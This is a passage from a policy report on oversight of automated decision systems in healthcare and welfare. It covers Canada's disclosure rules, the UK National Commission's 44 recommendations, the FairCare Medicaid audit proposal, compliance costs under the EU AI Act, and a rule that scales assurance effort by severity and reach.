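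Canada's directive has a strong rule on disclosure. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to publish the impact assessment and at least a summary of the peer review's findings before launching a system. Outsiders can then object before the system harms anyone. The government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that the review applies to systems at impact level 2 and above.

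Voluntary frameworks can gain legal weight when another rule refers to them. In Texas, for example, HB 149 gives a company a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's guidance or a similar framework. The Joint Commission could make its guidance effectively compulsory for many hospitals by adding it to its accreditation standards. But following a framework recognised in one country may not satisfy the law in another. Buscemi and colleagues note that NIST's framework is not aligned with the legal duties in EU law.

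A hospital that writes its own policy can combine the best parts of these frameworks: the written responsibilities in Article 17 of the EU AI Act, the testing before deployment in M-25-21, and Canada's publication before launch. It also has to name a person outside the project who can switch the system off, which most of the frameworks don't require.

### The UK's plan for shared responsibility

The UK has gone furthest in trying to spread these duties across a whole health system. In September 2025 its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026) summarises the Commission's conclusion that regulation and assurance must become more proportionate, cover a product's whole life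 and involve the whole system.

The Commission heard from more than 12,000 people. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that the Commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and that 73% of respondents thought the current framework insufficient to ensure safety and performance. People who answer such calls usually have strong views, so the figure is weak evidence of what the general public thinks. The Commission also drew on workshops where 78 members of the public discussed the subject at length. They made accuracy their top priority and human oversight a condition of use.

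Two recommendations in the press release *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) deal directly with transparency. The public should be able to search for safety information about a specific AI device, including adverse incidents, and patients should be told, through a "proportionate approach", when AI plays a part in their care. The search tool would probably do more for safety, because a hospital could use it to check whether a fault had already occurred elsewhere, but it will work only if hospitals and companies report their incidents.

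On responsibility, the Commission wants manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators each to have distinct duties. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* sets out how this would work:

- Contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers would state each side's risk controls and regulatory commitments, so that frontline staff aren't left with responsibilities they lack the support to meet.
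- The health department would bring organisations together to ensure that patients have access to redress if their care falls below a reasonable standard.
- A "readiness toolbox" would help hospitals judge whether they can deploy a particular product safely. Hospitals would share their own methods and get access to other hospitals' in return.
- The regulator could fine manufacturers that break the law.

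The Commission also found that manufacturers themselves place many AI products in Class I, the lowest-risk class of medical device, so regulators know little about their risks. It suggests that some of these products need more than self-registration. For new models, it recommends staged authorisation, which it compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Selected hospitals would use a model under close supervision while they gathered the evidence for full approval.

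Each part of managing AI's safety needs one owner, because when responsibility is shared, it can easily happen that no one takes it. Rosie Benneyworth, the interim head of England's health safety investigator, says in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (Taylor, 2026) that managing AI's safety is not the job of any one organisation. She is right about the task as a whole, and she also welcomes the Commission's call for clear lines of accountability.

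Medical Protection, which defends doctors against negligence claims, welcomed the Commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink", blamed for risks they can't realistically manage. It was disappointed that the Commission made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law. The criticism is fair, although Medical Protection's members would gain from such a change. A contract can settle how a hospital and a manufacturer divide the cost of a mistake, but it doesn't make it easier for an injured patient to claim against the manufacturer. The EU's revised liability directive makes such claims easier.

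MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) records that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. Acceptance has not yet created new duties. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the first steps include draft guidance on changes to AI devices, due by December 2026, and a consultation in 2027 on how to classify them. The government has promised only to explore options for staged authorisation. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) says that a roadmap with timelines and responsibilities for every recommendation is due by spring 2027. Until it is published, it will be hard to hold anyone to a particular recommendation.

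### FairCare: using existing powers in Medicaid

Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. States run it under federal rules, and many pay private insurers, called managed care organisations, to manage patients' care. The Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026) warns that patients, clinicians and regulators often can't see how these insurers' algorithms reach decisions, or whether a person meaningfully reviewed them. Civil rights enforcement relies mainly on individual complaints, but the harm is often visible only as a pattern across many patients.

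The proposal's two core reforms are Community Algorithmic Impact Statements and Nursing-Led AI Audit Brigades. In this report's terms, the first is a form of disclosure and the second a form of independent checking. Patients would also get stronger rights to explanations and appeals, and contracts would limit exploitative reuse of their data.

FairCare's main attraction is that it needs no new legislation. It would work through federal Medicaid guidance, civil rights enforcement, certification standards for health software and the states' contracts with insurers. The certification route has become much harder since the proposal appeared in June, because the federal agency responsible has removed its model card and risk management requirements. State contracts look most promising, since a state can make payment depend on an audit without waiting for federal action.

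Nurses are well placed to judge whether a refusal made clinical sense, but they would need statisticians and records of unappealed refusals to find a bias across thousands of decisions. The Federation of American Scientists expects companies to build their products to the strictest standard that applies to them, which would spread the benefits beyond Medicaid. That may happen if several large states act together, but a company could sell a separate version to a state that acts alone.

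### What assurance costs, and who pays without it

Critics of the AI Act say it overburdens providers, especially small ones. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The total is about 5% to 9% of the system's price. But a study for the Commission estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain.

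The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the larger figures. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), it warned that a company with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system. Researchers at CEPS, a think tank that had worked on the Commission's study, replied that the highest estimates assumed that a company was not already doing any of the required work.

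Both sides are partly right, because the cost depends heavily on the company. Makers of medical devices already need a quality management system, and Article 17 lets them build the new duties into it. A start-up selling its first benefits-scoring program may have to create such a system from scratch. All these estimates predate the final law and omit local testing by hospitals, so they are at best a rough guide.

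Article 17 allows a provider to scale its procedures to its size, but not to lower the level of protection. This is the right rule, because a company with ten employees can sell a tool that assesses a million patients, and its small size does not reduce the harm from an error.

Small hospitals have a different problem, because they need as many cases as large hospitals but see fewer patients. The hospital in the triage example sees about 100 critically ill adults a month, so it collected its 400 pilot cases in four months. A hospital that sees ten a month would need more than three years. Reviewing 400 records at 15 minutes each takes 100 hours of doctors' time at either hospital, but the small one has a tenth as many patients.

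Small organisations therefore have to share evidence. A small hospital could rely on a larger one's pilot if the patients and staffing are similar, then check its own data feeds and review every case its nurses miss. OMB tells US agencies to reuse one another's assessments of AI performance. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, the UK Commission's research partner, says the real test will be whether the health service has the capacity and skills to implement and monitor AI safely. A hospital that can't manage these checks even with shared evidence should leave the tool switched off, since its nurses can already assess patients without it.

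The strongest reply to complaints about the cost of assurance is that skipping it moves the cost to the people affected. In the housing program that counted loans as wages, an audit of 300 refusals found that seven applicants (2.3%) should have received support. At that rate, if the agency refuses 5,000 people a year, about 117 are refused wrongly. If each would have received €300 a month for a year, together they lose roughly €420,000. The audit costs €30,000 if a full review costs €100 a case. The agency's budget shows the audit as an expense and the wrongly withheld support as a saving, so officials who look only at the budget will conclude that they can't afford audits.

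Assurance can also harm people if it delays a tool that works. For a good triage tool, each extra month of testing may mean missed cases that it would have caught. This is a reason to stage approval, as the UK Commission proposes, and to spend less effort on systems that can do little damage.

### A rule for scaling the effort

Canada's directive already sets stricter duties for riskier systems. A questionnaire assigns each system to one of four levels, ranging from brief, reversible effects to permanent ones. Departments that plan enough safeguards get 15% taken off their score, but a combined framework would do better without this reduction. It can move a system just above the threshold for the third level down to the second, where a person need not make the final decision. Rating a system as if its safeguards had failed is safer, because part of quality assurance is finding out whether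 they work.

A simple rule starts with the worst error that could plausibly happen to one person:

| Worst plausible error | Example | Minimum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Minor and easily corrected | A misdirected appointment letter | A named owner, a quick local check and a way to report mistakes |
| Serious, but someone will notice in time to correct it | A benefit refused, with reasons the claimant can check | Also a local test against a written limit, an appeal route and a yearly outside review of random decisions |
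| Serious, and hard or impossible to reverse | A critically ill patient left waiting | Also a full assurance case, a silent run, a pilot, an independent audit before wide use, continuous monitoring and someone who can stop use at once |

A system belongs in the middle row only if someone is likely to discover its errors. A wrongly refused claim is reversible in principle, but if the refusal letter gives no reasons and the claimant loses her home before anyone reviews the decision, the system belongs in the bottom row.

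Next, estimate reach, the number of people a fault could harm before anyone finds it:

reach = people assessed per month × share harmed by the fault × months until discovery

If the answer is more than about 1,000, the system moves down one row in the table, to the next level of effort. This threshold is a matter of judgement, and a small agency may want a lower one. A low reach never justifies less effort for a system in the bottom row, because even one avoidable death is serious.

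Suppose a program assesses 10,000 people a month and a fault harms 2% of them. If the agency checks its decisions once a year, the fault could harm 2,400 people before anyone finds it. If it checks every two months, the number falls to 400. An agency with few staff can therefore replace some testing before launch with frequent checks and quick corrections when errors can be undone, but it needs the evidence before launch when they can't.
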